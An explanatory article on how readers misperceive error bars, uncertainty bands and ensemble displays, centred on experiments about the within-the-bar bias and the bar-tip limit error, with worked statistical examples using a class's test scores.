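# Perceptual biases in reading error bars, uncertainty bands and ensemble forecasts

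## What uncertainty charts show and how misreading is measured

Many published numbers are estimates, such as a party's share of the vote in a poll, the average effect of a drug, or tomorrow's low temperature. Charts of estimates often show a range of possible values along with the best guess. The error bar, a line through a plotted value that marks an interval around it, is the most familiar way to do this. A forecast curve may have a shaded band for the same purpose, and some newer designs draw multiple possible outcomes instead of an interval. Researchers have tested how people read these charts since at least the 1980s. Some of the mistakes they found are random, but others go in the same direction from reader to reader.

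Three biases are central to the subject. Within-the-bar bias leads people to judge a value inside a bar that depicts a mean as more likely than a value outside the bar that is equally far from the mean. In the sine illusion, a shaded strip of constant vertical width looks thinner where it slopes steeply. Readers who use the distance heuristic judge a difference by the gap between two plotted points and mostly ignore the spread around each.

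### One set of scores, drawn several ways

Suppose 25 pupils take a test and score 50 on average. The simplest chart of this result is a bar that rises from zero to 50. The bar doesn't show how far individual scores spread around the mean, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 10 and the scores follow a normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve, about 68% of them lie within one SD of the mean, between 40 and 60, and about 95% lie within two, between 30 and 70.

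The mean is uncertain too, because another 25 pupils would have produced a slightly different one. The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples, and for a mean it equals the SD divided by the square root of the sample size. Here that is 10 / √25 = 2. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, associates the SD with the dispersion of the data and the SE with the precision of the mean. With 2,500 pupils the SE would shrink to 0.2, but the pupils would be just as varied as before. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that some people will mistake SE bars around a mean for the variability of the data.

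A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 50 − 3.92 to 50 + 3.92, or about 46 to 54. (The 1.96 comes from the normal curve. With only 25 observations, a stricter calculation uses 2.06, which moves each end by about 0.2.) The 95% means that, in repeated samples, intervals calculated this way would cover the true parameter 95% of the time. Here that parameter is the mean of all the pupils who might have sat the test. Most people would rather say that the true mean has a 95% chance of lying between 46 and 54. Heer, in *Uncertainty*, a university lecture on visualization, marks that reading as wrong because the confidence level describes the procedure.

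A prediction interval is meant to contain a single future value, such as the score of a twenty-sixth pupil, with a stated probability. It has to allow for both the variation among pupils (SD 10) and the uncertainty about the mean (SE 2). Together they give √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2, and 1.96 times that is almost exactly 20, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 30 to 70. More data would barely narrow it. Readers need the confidence interval to judge how precisely the test has estimated the average, and the prediction interval to judge what one pupil may score. Either interval can appear on a chart as the same thin line with caps, and so can an SD or an SE.

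| What the error bar shows | Where it ends | Share of single scores inside it |
|---|---|---|
| One SE each side | 48 and 52 | about 16% |
| 95% confidence interval | 46 and 54 | about 30% |
| One SD each side | 40 and 60 | about 68% |
| 95% prediction interval | 30 and 70 | about 95% |

A reader who mistakes the 95% confidence interval for the range of pupils' scores will expect it to contain 95% of the pupils, when it contains only about 30%. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* notes that error bars can show standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals, among other things, so readers can learn little from an error bar without a label.

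If the class sits a test every month, a chart can show the monthly means as a line surrounded by an uncertainty band, a shaded strip that shows an interval at every point along the horizontal axis. In the month with the mean of 50, a band of 95% confidence intervals would stretch from 46 to 54. Its width there is the vertical distance of 8 points, however steep the line is.

An ensemble is a set of possible outcomes or forecasts, each drawn as its own line or dot. For the class, an ensemble might show twenty possible paths of a new pupil's marks over the year. In the month in question, about nineteen of the lines would pass between 30 and 70, most of them near the middle. According to *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026), separate lines help people judge spread and shape but leave them to infer the most likely outcome. A summary like the band is compact and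 familiar, but it can make a forecast look more certain than it is.

A quantile dotplot also divides the distribution, but into pieces of equal probability. It stacks dots at evenly spaced quantiles (a quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution falls), so with 20 dots, each represents a 5% probability. For the test scores, three of the 20 dots are above 60, so a reader can count a 15% chance of a score that high; the exact figure is 16%. In a bus example from Padilla, Kay and Hullman's *Uncertainty Visualization*, 18 of 20 dots are at eight minutes or later, so the rider has a 90% chance of waiting at least that long.

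The last display, the hypothetical outcome plot, is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from a distribution, so the mark for a pupil's score might jump from 43 to 58 to 51. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, changed the frame every 400 milliseconds. At that pace a viewer sees 25 frames in ten seconds. About four should show a score above 60, but two or six would not be unusual, so the viewer's impression has its own sampling error. The designer must still choose whether to show the spread of scores or the precision of the mean. If each frame showed the mean of a new sample of 25 pupils, the mark would move mostly between 46 and 54.

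### How researchers elicit a judgement

Researchers infer how a reader understood a chart from the reader's answers or actions, so the form of the question matters. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 86 evaluations of uncertainty displays and split them into 372 separate lines of analysis. About a quarter of these used rating scales with fixed steps. Only 4% had people draw or adjust a graph, and about 8% examined a decision.

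In a likelihood rating, the participant sees the bar with its mean of 50 and a test value, say 45 on one trial and 55 on another, and rates how likely a pupil is to have got that score, perhaps from 1 to 7. The task is quick and requires no arithmetic, but a 5 on such a scale corresponds to no particular probability, so the ratings are meaningful only relative to each other. People also tend to spread their answers over the available categories (Hullman, 2016, *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*), which can skew the results by itself.

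Drawing tasks get closer than ratings to what readers imagine. In *The Uniformity Fallacy*, Wilmer and Kerns showed people bar graphs from psychology textbooks and asked them to sketch each graph and add 20 dots per bar, as a best guess at the values behind the average. They then recorded the positions of the dots for the bars with the highest and lowest means in each graph. Their measures included the share of dots beyond the tip of the bar. Because each person draws a whole distribution, the drawings show whether a lopsided average rating comes from a small bias in everyone or a large bias in a few people.

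Researchers can also ask people to estimate a frequency from a chart. In their experiment on hypothetical outcome plots, Hullman and colleagues told participants that the charts showed measurements of a chemical in vials of seawater, and asked how many times out of 100 a measurement would exceed a marked level. They used that wording because people reason better about frequencies than about probabilities, and they scored each answer by its distance from the true figure. They chose not to ask how confident people felt because, they argued, no level of confidence is the correct one. In the drawing study, people who were surer of where they had put their dots tended to draw flatter, less bell-shaped data (a correlation of −0.27), which is another reason to be cautious about using confidence as a measure.

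Asking people to make a decision with a payoff is the test closest to how they use charts outside the laboratory. Fygenson and colleagues asked members of the public to act as operators of an electrical circuit in an area of high fire danger. Participants saw a wind forecast with an uncertainty band and decided whether to switch the circuit off in case the wind passed 50 miles per hour. A correct action earned 5 cents, switching off always cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on when the wind passed 50 miles per hour cost 10 cents. If p is the probability that the wind passes 50 miles per hour, leaving the circuit on earns an average of 5(1 − p) − 10p cents and switching it off earns 5p − 2. These are equal at p = 0.35. In the first experiment, p was 0, 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95%, so the best policy was to leave the circuit on at 25% or below and switch it off at 50% or above.

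The band in that task showed a 50% interval, and the researchers note that a participant could match the best policy by switching off whenever the band rose above the line. Good choices are therefore weak evidence of good reading. Bad choices are ambiguous too, and *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical decision about whether to salt a car park overnight. Salting when it does not freeze loses 10 points, and failing to salt when it does loses 100, so salting is the better choice once the chance of frost exceeds one in eleven. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its SD is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, which puts the chance of frost at 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9% respectively. The best policy is therefore to salt when the SD is 4 or 5. A participant who does not salt when the SD is 4 may have misjudged the chance of frost,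 or may have judged it correctly and then chosen badly.

The same example shows how much any chart could help. A rational person who knew only the average risk would never salt and would lose about 8 points a night. One who used the spread perfectly would lose about 5.7. Showing uncertainty can therefore reduce the loss by at most about 2.3 points a night, and an experimenter who found two displays half a point apart would need that figure to judge whether the gap was large.

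*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) put both kinds of question to people who looked at the same displays, to see how far the answers diverged. The displays were quantile dotplots, density plots (smooth curves of probability) and interval bars adapted to include exact probabilities.

### When an error counts as a bias

A response is biased only if it deviates from a correct answer that participants could have found. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) test for this by asking whether a rational agent who perceived the information perfectly could have worked out the best response from it. A person who takes an umbrella because of a sound forecast of rain has made no mistake if it doesn't rain. Nor has a participant who doesn't treat a car park for ice on a frosty night because the chart showed only the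 mean temperature, 5 degrees. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flawed human behaviour, and only 10 had given participants enough information to justify those conclusions. Wu and colleagues cite surveys that found well-defined tasks are also rare in visualization research.

Confidence intervals make it hard to define the correct answer to a question. If readers are asked how likely the true mean is to lie between 46 and 54, a statistician who defines probability as long-run frequency will object that the true mean is fixed and has no frequency. Hullman recommends asking about repetitions of the study instead, because their results do have frequencies. The mean of a repeat sample of 25 pupils will land inside the first sample's interval about 83% of the time, rather than 95%, because the repeat sample has a sampling error of its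 own.

Comparing two values avoids much of this trouble. If a distribution is symmetric around a mean of 50, scores of 45 and 55 are equally likely whatever the SD, so participants do not need to know the SD and researchers do not need to know what a rating of 5 means. If people consistently rate 45 as more likely than 55, the difference is a bias. In the drawing task, an unbiased participant would likewise place ten dots on each side of the bar's tip.

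The assumption of symmetry fails for skewed data. Suppose waiting times have a mean of 50 minutes and an SD of 10, as before, but follow a gamma distribution, a common model for quantities that cannot be negative and have a longer tail on the high side. The density at 45 is then about 1.2 times the density at 55. A reader who rated 45 as 20% more likely would be right, but an experimenter who assumed symmetry would wrongly record a bias. A summary display can hide the skew from both of them. In *Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization With jk-Plots*, Piccolotto, Pahr and colleagues (2026) fitted a normal model to gamma-distributed data, and the resulting box plots showed the skew less faithfully than ordinary box plots. Wilmer and Kerns defend their benchmark of ten dots on each side by arguing that the published studies behind their graphs assumed symmetric data in their own analyses.

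People can also reach correct answers by a faulty method. A large gap between two means is often a reliable difference, so people who ignore the error bars will do well on charts that show one. Hullman advises including cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as small but reliable differences.

Bias is different from scatter. Suppose two readers estimate how many pupils in 100 score above 60, and the correct answer is 16. If they answer 6 and 26, each is wrong by 10, but their average is correct and they show no common bias. If both answer 26, each is still wrong by 10, but they share an upward bias of 10. These cases look the same in a study that reports only the size of the errors. In the survey by Hullman and colleagues, about 30% of the analyses calculated error and about 5% recorded its direction. The distinction matters for judging remedies. Padilla and colleagues credit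 quantile dotplots with less variable probability estimates than density plots, but those estimates could still be biased.

Some readers do not know what the interval represents. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, 27% of the students connected error bars with standard deviations, 6% with standard errors and 2% with confidence intervals, while 25% thought of a range. A reader who mistakes the SE bar from 48 to 52 for an SD will put the chance of a score above 55 at 0.6%, when it is 31%, and will make the same error about scores below 45. Because this kind of misunderstanding makes the imagined spread too narrow or too wide by the same amount on both sides, comparing 45 with 55 does not detect it. A clear label may be enough to correct it. A reader who knows that the bar shows an SE but still finds 45 more plausible than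 55 is making a different error.

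## Why values inside a bar are judged more likely than values outside it

A bar that shows a mean covers values on only one side of it. When the pupils' average of 50 is drawn as a bar rising from zero, a score of 45 falls in the coloured area and a score of 55 falls in the blank space above, although both are 5 points from the mean. Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted*, traced the within-the-bar bias to this asymmetry. Five of their six experiments measured the bias under different conditions, chosen to rule out other explanations. They used the sixth to test whether the bias alters a decision.

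### The first five experiments

In Experiment 1, 76 students saw a bar with error bars and rated, on a 9-point scale, how likely a particular value was to belong to the data behind the mean. The average rating was 5.05 for a value inside the bar and 3.00 for a value outside it that was equally far from the mean. The bias also appeared on graphs without error bars. A plain bar gives no sign that any data lie beyond its tip, which could explain the bias on those graphs. That explanation is less plausible for graphs with error bars, which extend equally far above and below the tip and so gave students who noticed them a reason to treat the two sides alike.

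A rising bar always covers the lower values, so the students may have thought low values were more common. Experiment 2 therefore added bars that hung from an axis at the top of the graph and covered the higher values. With these bars, people judged the higher value more likely. If they had generally preferred low numbers, or the lower part of the page, they would have judged the lower value more likely on both kinds of graph.

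Experiment 3 tested whether the bias came from the size of the numbers. Scores of 45 and 55 are equally far from 50, but 55 may seem more extreme just because it is larger. Newman and Scholl therefore set the mean at zero and asked about +5 and −5, which differ only in sign, and the bias remained.

Participants in these experiments answered after the bar had disappeared, so misremembering the mean could have biased their answers. Someone who remembers a mean of 50 as 47 will think that 45 is 2 points away and 55 is 8 points away. But people still favoured the inside value in Experiment 4, where the bar stayed on the screen during the judgement. The memory error would also have had to be large to explain the effect. If scores are normally distributed with an SD of 10, a reader who places the mean at 49 should think 45 about 1.1 times as likely as 55. To think it twice as likely, the reader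 would have to place the mean at 43.

In the earlier experiments, each person judged only one value and may not have noticed that another value lay just as far from the mean. In Experiment 5, each participant judged both values. On average, they still rated the inside value as more likely, but 73% rated the two equally. This suggests that the bias comes from a minority, perhaps people who make the bar-tip limit error and take the top of the bar as the upper limit of the data.

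Across the whole series Newman and Scholl found the bias in college students, in adults from the wider community and in people recruited online.

### Could readers be assuming skewed data?

In skewed data such as waiting times, which have a long tail of high values, 45 really can be more likely than 55. Experiment 1 cannot distinguish readers who have such data in mind from biased readers.

The hanging bars rule out the simplest version of the objection, because turning a bar upside down doesn't change what a reader knows about waiting times. But readers may still take the axis where the bar starts as a limit on the data. If a bar hangs from 100, a reader could infer that 100 is the maximum and that the long tail runs downwards, and would then be right to think 55 more likely than 45. This is less plausible in Experiment 3, where the mean was zero, because a quantity that can be negative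 has no natural minimum at zero, but readers could still suppose that the data stop at the bottom of the chart. An experimenter can prevent this inference by telling readers the range of the data.

In the second experiment of *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs* (Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues, 2018), 818 US residents recruited online imagined that their blood glucose had been at an ideal 100 mg/dL at the start of the week, and that 30 later tests had differed from this by between −40% and +40%, with an average change of zero. The vertical axis covered the same range, so its limits were equally far from the mean, whichever way the bar pointed. Participants then rated the likelihood of a reading of 80 and a reading of 120 on a 7-point scale.

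The same reading was inside the bar for one group and outside it for another, so comparing their answers controls for beliefs about glucose. On graphs without error bars, people gave the reading of 120 an average likelihood rating of 5.12 when a falling bar covered it and 4.20 when it lay above a rising bar. The reading of 80 averaged 4.51 inside a rising bar and 4.06 below a falling one. A symmetric range doesn't guarantee a symmetric distribution, but these participants had little reason to infer opposite skews from the direction of the bar. This comparison is better evidence against the skewness objection than either the hanging bars or the zero mean alone.

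Prior beliefs still mattered. People who saw a falling bar rated the inside value 1.06 points above the outside one, while people who saw a rising bar rated it only 0.31 points above. If the bar's effect simply adds to a general belief that high glucose readings are more common, the bar contributes (1.06 + 0.31) / 2 ≈ 0.69 points and the belief (1.06 − 0.31) / 2 ≈ 0.38. A study that used only falling bars would have overstated the bar's effect by about half.

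The objection applies more strongly to the third experiment, which used real data. Okan and colleagues took a bar graph from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that showed average daily calories from added sugar by age and sex. They gave 611 online participants either the original graph, a version with a dot at each mean, or a table. Women aged 20 to 39 averaged 275 kilocalories, and participants rated how likely a woman of that age was to have consumed about 125 or about 425 on a given day.

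| Display | Rating of 125 kcal | Rating of 425 kcal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 5.26 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Dots | 4.41 | 2.72 | 1.69 |
| Table | 4.25 | 3.01 | 1.24 |

Daily sugar intake cannot be negative, and a few people probably eat a great deal. If intake followed a gamma distribution with an SD of 200, for instance, 125 would be about 2.6 times as likely as 425. Readers of the table, who saw no bar, also thought the lower figure more likely. Nearly half of the 2.64-point difference among readers of the bars can therefore be explained without the bars. The bars added 1.40 points compared with the table, or 0.95 compared with the dots. Okan and colleagues tested both comparisons and found a clear effect each time, so their conclusion holds, but 2.64 is too high an estimate of the bias.

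The limited evidence on what readers imagine behind a bar doesn't suggest that they knowingly picture a skewed distribution. In the drawing study by Wilmer and Kerns, about one person in three pictured data that were roughly as frequent at the edges of the range as in the middle. A participant in *The Paradox of Certainty* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2025) explained that most scores were probably close to the top of the bar. If many scores are just below the mean, others must lie above it to balance them, and someone who pictures the data as filling the bar leaves out those higher scores.

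### What the ratings imply about probability

Converting the 2.05-point gap in Experiment 1 into probabilities requires an assumption about how people used the scale. If they chose ratings in proportion to probability, the inside value seemed 5.05 / 3.00 ≈ 1.7 times as likely as the outside value. If the scale ran from 1 to 9, a rating of 1 meant no chance, and the steps above it were equal, the ratio is 4.05 / 2.00 ≈ 2. If each step meant a doubling of likelihood, the ratio is about 4.1. There is no basis in the ratings alone for preferring one of these assumptions.

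The pupils' scores, which have a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, can illustrate the effect of such ratios. Suppose a reader pictures the usual bell curve but increases the weight of every score inside the bar by the same factor.

| Extra weight inside the bar | Imagined share of pupils below 50 | Imagined chance of a score above 60 | Imagined mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16% | 50 |
| 1.7 times | 63% | 12% | 47.9 |
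| 2 times | 67% | 11% | 47.3 |
| 4.1 times | 80% | 6% | 45.1 |

The bias could then range from modest to serious. The last column also shows that the imagined scores no longer average 50 in any of these pictures, so a reader who holds one of them misses the one fact the bar was meant to convey.

Experiment 1 probably sits at the high end. Its gap covers about a quarter of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, but the experiment had no display without a bar for comparison, so the gap may include some ordinary preference for lower values. In Okan and colleagues' glucose experiment, where averaging the rising and falling bars removes that preference, the bar moved ratings by about 11% of the scale. For sugar the figure was 16% compared with dots and 23% compared with the table. (Different scales and different questions make these only roughly comparable.)

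### From a closed shape to a likelihood

Newman and Scholl suggest that the bias arises from the way people see objects. In their account, the visual system treats the area inside a bar as one object because the bar's edges form a closed outline, and it treats the blank space above as background. The reader needs only the position of the tip, but attention to one part of an object tends to spread to the rest, which in a rising bar lies below the tip. When the reader then judges how likely a particular value is, a value inside the bar falls in the region the reader has already attended to, so the reader gives it more weight and mistakes that weight for likelihood.

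Most of the large literature on the second step, the spread of attention, uses a test that Egly, Driver and Rafal devised in 1994. Two parallel rectangles appear on a screen, and one end of one of them brightens briefly. A target then appears, usually at the brightened end but sometimes at the other end of the same rectangle or at the nearest end of the other rectangle, which are equally far from the brightened end. *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?* (Pilz, Roggeveen and colleagues, 2012) reports that people in the original study responded 40 milliseconds faster when the target was at the brightened end, and that when it was elsewhere they responded 13 milliseconds faster if it was on the same rectangle. The 13-millisecond advantage is the evidence that attention spreads through an object. It is weaker if the ends of the rectangles are missing, which fits the idea that a closed outline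 matters.

The 13-millisecond effect is small, and later work has made it look less secure. Pilz and colleagues tested 60 people in one experiment and 120 in another, and only a few individuals showed a reliable advantage for the same object. As a group, people showed it only when the rectangles were horizontal. Francis and Thunell (2022), in *Excess success in articles on object-based attention*, examined 37 articles that each reported at least four experiments. In 19 of them, the experiments succeeded too consistently for their sample sizes, with an estimated chance below 10% that repeating them would succeed as well. Francis and Thunell then ran the rectangle test on 264 students and found an overall advantage of 14 milliseconds, with an advantage of 33 milliseconds for horizontal rectangles and a disadvantage of 4 for vertical ones.

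Most bars on charts are vertical, but this is a less serious problem for the explanation than it seems. With vertical rectangles, staying on the same object means moving attention up or down, and switching objects means moving it sideways. People seem to find sideways movement easier. If the two influences add, Francis and Thunell's figures imply an object effect of about 14 milliseconds and a sideways advantage of about 18. On a bar chart, the scores of 45 and 55 lie directly below and above the tip, so the sideways advantage favours neither and only the object effect should matter.

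It is unclear whether that effect is dependable. Grignolio, Meyyappan and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Object Prioritization in Vision*, tested 30 people and found a 50-millisecond advantage for the same object with horizontal rectangles and a 48-millisecond disadvantage with vertical ones, so the two nearly cancel out. Yet electrical recordings from the same people's scalps showed that the rectangles had influenced where attention went before the target appeared. The study's longer and less predictable delay before the target may have given the effect time to fade. Attention does seem to respond to objects, but the effect on behaviour is small and sometimes absent. None of these experiments asked anybody how likely something was, so the link from attention to likelihood is still a conjecture.

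Experiments with actual charts support the explanation more directly. In *Confidence Intervals and the Within-the-Bar Bias*, Pentoney and Berger (2016) varied the contrast of bars that carried 95% confidence intervals. People showed less bias when the bar was fainter, and none when they saw the interval without a bar. In the sugar experiment, bars raised the rating of the inside value by 0.85 points compared with dots, and lowered the rating of the outside value by only 0.10. This roughly fits the idea that values inside the bar gain weight, although the outside value's rating was already low and couldn't fall much further.

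Okan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people underestimate averages on graphs with rising bars, as if the body of the bar pulled their estimates down. This support is weaker than it seems, because in *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs* (2019), people overestimated the average height of a set of bars by about 4 pixels. Estimating the average of several visible bar tips also differs from imagining the data behind one bar. The two tasks may well need separate explanations, as Kang, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Estimating Bar Graph Averages*.

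Kang and colleagues propose a different explanation for the bias with single bars. A bar that shows only a mean doesn't show the distribution, so readers asked about the distribution fall back on their everyday experience that objects usually have something in them. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, similarly describe the bar as a visual metaphor for containing values. On this view, the bias comes from an inference about what bars mean and doesn't require attention to spread. Both accounts predict that the bias will reverse when the bar hangs from the top and disappear when the bar is removed, so the experiments above can't distinguish between them. Eye-tracking, which Okan and colleagues recommend for future work, might help. If attention is the cause, people who look longer at the inside of the bar should show more bias.

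### Effects on decisions

In Newman and Scholl's Experiment 6, 270 people imagined running a car tyre company. They could adjust the tyres' tensile strength up or down, but had no reason to, because they learned that the tested tyres averaged zero and that zero was the ideal value for safety. People who saw the average as the top of a rising bar often chose to increase the strength, and people who saw it as the bottom of a hanging bar often chose to decrease it.

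The within-the-bar bias predicts this pattern. A rising bar covers the values below zero, so a biased reader imagines too many weak tyres and wants to strengthen them. A sound decision doesn't require symmetric data, at least under one common assumption about harm. If the harm grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, the average harm after an adjustment s is the variance of the scores plus (mean + s)², which is smallest when s is minus the mean. The mean was zero, so the best adjustment was zero too, however skewed the scores were. (If harm grew in plain proportion to distance, the median would matter instead, and a person who assumed skewed data could defend a small change.)

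A simpler explanation is that a rising bar makes people think of going up. The tyre decisions can't rule this out, because both explanations predict the same choices. But in the glucose ratings, people who saw a rising bar thought the low reading more likely than the high one. They would need to believe this to want an increase, and a suggestion of upward movement alone wouldn't produce that belief.

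Okan and colleagues based their health decision task on the tyre task. The participants in their first experiment were 458 undergraduates at the University of Granada, although Kang and colleagues describe the participants as medical professionals. The students imagined an ideal glucose reading of 120 mg/dL followed by a week of readings that varied by up to 20% in either direction, with an average change of zero. One group had only this text, while the others also saw a rising or a falling bar, with or without error bars. Everyone then moved a slider to choose a treatment that would slightly lower or slightly raise their glucose, or to leave it alone. The slider recorded values from −50 to 50, which participants couldn't see.

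Students who saw a rising bar set the slider 0.38 standard deviations higher than the text-only group, and those who saw a falling bar set it 0.52 lower. Their preferences averaged 3.1 points towards raising glucose and 7.5 points towards lowering it, respectively. Half the distance between these averages, 5.3 points, estimates the effect of the bar's direction. Averaged across the two groups, there was also a general preference of 2.2 points for lower glucose. The 5.3-point shift is mild, about a tenth of the way from the midpoint to the end of the slider, and none of the students had a reason to take the treatment.

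Okan and colleagues suspected that 120 had seemed high to some participants, since a fasting level of 126 is associated with a diagnosis of diabetes, so they started the second experiment from 100. The effect was larger than in the first. Preferences averaged 3.0 points towards raising glucose and 12.4 towards lowering it, so the effect of the bar's direction was 7.7 points and the general preference for lower glucose was 4.7. Participants may still have worried about high glucose, because the range of the readings had doubled and the highest imagined reading was 140, close to the 144 of the first experiment. The falling-bar and text-only groups differed by 0.91 standard deviations. If the slider settings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the text-only group would have set the slider higher than a randomly chosen person with a falling bar about 74% of the time. The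 rising-bar and text-only groups differed by only 0.23 standard deviations, and the person with a rising bar would have set the slider higher about 56% of the time.

Error bars made no reliable difference to the choices in either experiment. They reduced the bar's estimated effect on likelihood ratings from 0.69 to about 0.43 points, but this change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

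The researchers had expected graph literacy, the ability to understand information in graphs, to reduce the bias. In earlier studies, people with higher graph literacy had relied less on striking but uninformative features such as the height of a bar. In the first experiment, scores on a 13-question graph literacy test had no relation to the bias. In the second, where everyone had to look at the graph by itself for at least ten seconds, people with higher scores showed slightly more bias, both in their choices and in their likelihood ratings. The last experiment, which used the sugar graph, found the same tendency with bars. The correlation between graph literacy and bias was weak, at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. It was close to zero for dots and for the table.

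Okan and colleagues offer a plausible reason why people who read graphs well are more prone to the bias. To be misled about which values are likely, a reader must first connect the inside of the bar with the numbers on the vertical axis. Eye-tracking studies have found that people with low graph literacy spend less time on axis labels and scales, so some of them may never make the connection. They suspect that the relation reverses at the highest levels of skill, and that statisticians and expert scientists would show little bias, but their participants were students and members of the public, so the experiments didn't test this. In the sugar experiment, replacing bars with dots or a table made the largest difference to the people who were best at reading graphs, which suggests that they have the most to gain from a different chart. Participants nevertheless liked the bars best, giving them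 4.95 out of 7 on average for appeal, usefulness and trust, against 4.58 for the dots and 4.56 for the table.

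## What causes the bias towards the inside of bars, and what reduces it

A gap between two average ratings doesn't show how many readers are biased, because it could arise if most readers lean slightly towards values inside the bar or if a minority misread the chart completely. If the bias comes from attention spreading through the bar, most readers should lean slightly, since attention should work in much the same way for everyone. If only a few readers misread the chart completely, that would suggest they have a mistaken belief about what a bar shows.

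The two cases can look similar on average, as the pupils' test scores (mean 50, SD 10) show. If every reader gives the scores inside the bar 1.5 times their proper weight, each imagines that 60% of pupils scored below 50 and about 13% above 60, instead of the correct 50% and 16%. If four readers in five picture the scores correctly and the fifth thinks nobody scored above 50, the average imagined share is (4 × 50 + 100) / 5 = 60% below 50 and (4 × 16 + 0) / 5, or about 13%, above 60.

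The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias. If it arises because one reader in five misunderstands the bar, those readers may need only a clear explanation. An explanation would help less if the bias comes from the way people see shapes, and a different kind of chart might then work better.

### What people draw behind a bar

In *Two Graphs Walk Into a Bar*, Kerns and Wilmer (2021) introduced the drawing task with 20 dots per bar. About one person in five made the bar-tip limit error, putting all or nearly all of the dots below the tip. Kerns and Wilmer suggested that these people confuse bars that show means with bars that show counts. If a bar shows that a pupil has read 12 books, all 12 are below its top. A bar for an average score of 12 looks the same, but usually about half of the scores are higher.

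The drawings formed two clusters, one with about half of the dots outside the bar and one with hardly any. Kerns and Wilmer used a clustering method to set the boundary, and they count a drawing as an error if no more than 20% of its dots are outside. If everyone had a slight bias towards the inside of the bar, the drawings should have formed one cluster, with perhaps 8 of the 20 dots outside. If people placed dots at random with that 40% chance of landing outside, only about 5% of bars would have four or fewer dots there.

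Wilmer and Kerns repeated the task with four textbook graphs and found the error in 139 of 520 usable drawings, or 27%. The rate ranged only from 22% to 32% across the graphs. People who put few dots outside the bar on one graph also tended to do so on the others (average correlation 0.70), so the error looks more like a stable belief than a lapse of concentration.

Wang and colleagues gave 221 students a simpler task, which was to mark the average fitness score for each of two programmes. The instructions told them that the top edge of the bar was the average, and the researchers had already excluded 41 students who failed a test of calculating means. Even so, 33% of the students marked the wrong place in the early trials with bars, and 36% did in later ones. They most often chose the middle third of the bar, and one student did so "because the middle is what I presumed to be the average".

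That answer makes sense for somebody who thinks the bar contains the data, because scores spread evenly between zero and 50 would average 25. Taking the midpoint as the average also halves the apparent difference between groups. If two bars reach 40 and 60, their midpoints are only 10 points apart.

Some students made similar mistakes without any bars. On line graphs, where a dot marked each average, 24% made mistakes in the early trials. Most of them put the average somewhere along the line that joined the dots, but a few put it below the dots, and one of these said the average was halfway between the dots and the horizontal axis. This student seems to have imagined data in the empty space under a dot. The attention drawn by a closed outline can't explain this mistake, although it may still contribute when there is a bar.

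A minority also stands out in Newman and Scholl's fifth experiment. According to the reading notes *the within the bar bias* (2023), 27% of people rated the two values differently, and this group reliably favoured the one inside the bar. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bar Tip Limit Error and Characteristics of Drawn Data Distributions*, compare this figure with the error rates in Kerns and Wilmer's drawings and in Pentoney and Berger's ratings. The rates range from 20.6% to 27% across the three data sets, and the paper concludes that researchers had mistaken a small minority's error for a bias that everyone has.

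### Could a minority produce the whole effect?

If only a minority favours the inside value, the average gap between the ratings equals the minority's share of participants multiplied by the average gap in its ratings. The overall gap in Newman and Scholl's first experiment was 2.05 points. If 27% of people produced all of it, their ratings would have to differ by an average of 2.05 / 0.27 ≈ 7.6 points, close to the maximum of 8 on a 9-point scale. If 20% did, the difference would have to be over 10 points, which is impossible.

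This doesn't refute the minority account, because the experiment was small. If the 76 students were split evenly between the two values and their ratings had an SD of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 1.1 to 3.0. For a minority of 20% to produce a gap of 1.1, their ratings of the two values would have to differ by 5.5 points, which is large but believable for people who think that no data can lie above the tip. Some of the gap may also come from an ordinary preference for lower values.

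A minority of people could more easily explain the effect in Okan and colleagues' glucose experiment. The bar contributed about 0.69 points on a 7-point scale. If the whole effect came from 20% of people, their two ratings would have differed by an average of 3.5 points. If it came from 27%, the average difference would have been 2.6 points.

### Is there a bias without the misreading?

The drawing task could hide a small bias towards the inside of the bar in most participants. Cui and colleagues point out that Kerns and Wilmer told people the dots should average to the bar's value. Many participants drew neat, symmetrical rows of dots on either side of the tip, using few distinct values, and may have been following the instruction rather than drawing what they believed about the data.

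Cui and colleagues therefore varied the instruction in an experiment with 148 undergraduates. One version asked only for 20 dots that could be part of the data. Another reminded students that the bar's height showed an average and that data vary, and a third added that the vertical axis covered all possible values. The error rates were 16%, 22% and 28% respectively. These differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the reminders helped.

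The students who made the error put 98% of their dots inside the bar, and the dots averaged 15.7, about halfway up. The other students put 46% inside, so they showed no bias towards the inside of the bar. This is evidence against a bias shared by both groups, but it isn't conclusive, because the bar ended at about 30 on an axis that went up to 100. The students had more than twice as much room above the tip as below it, and many of them used it for a few very high scores.

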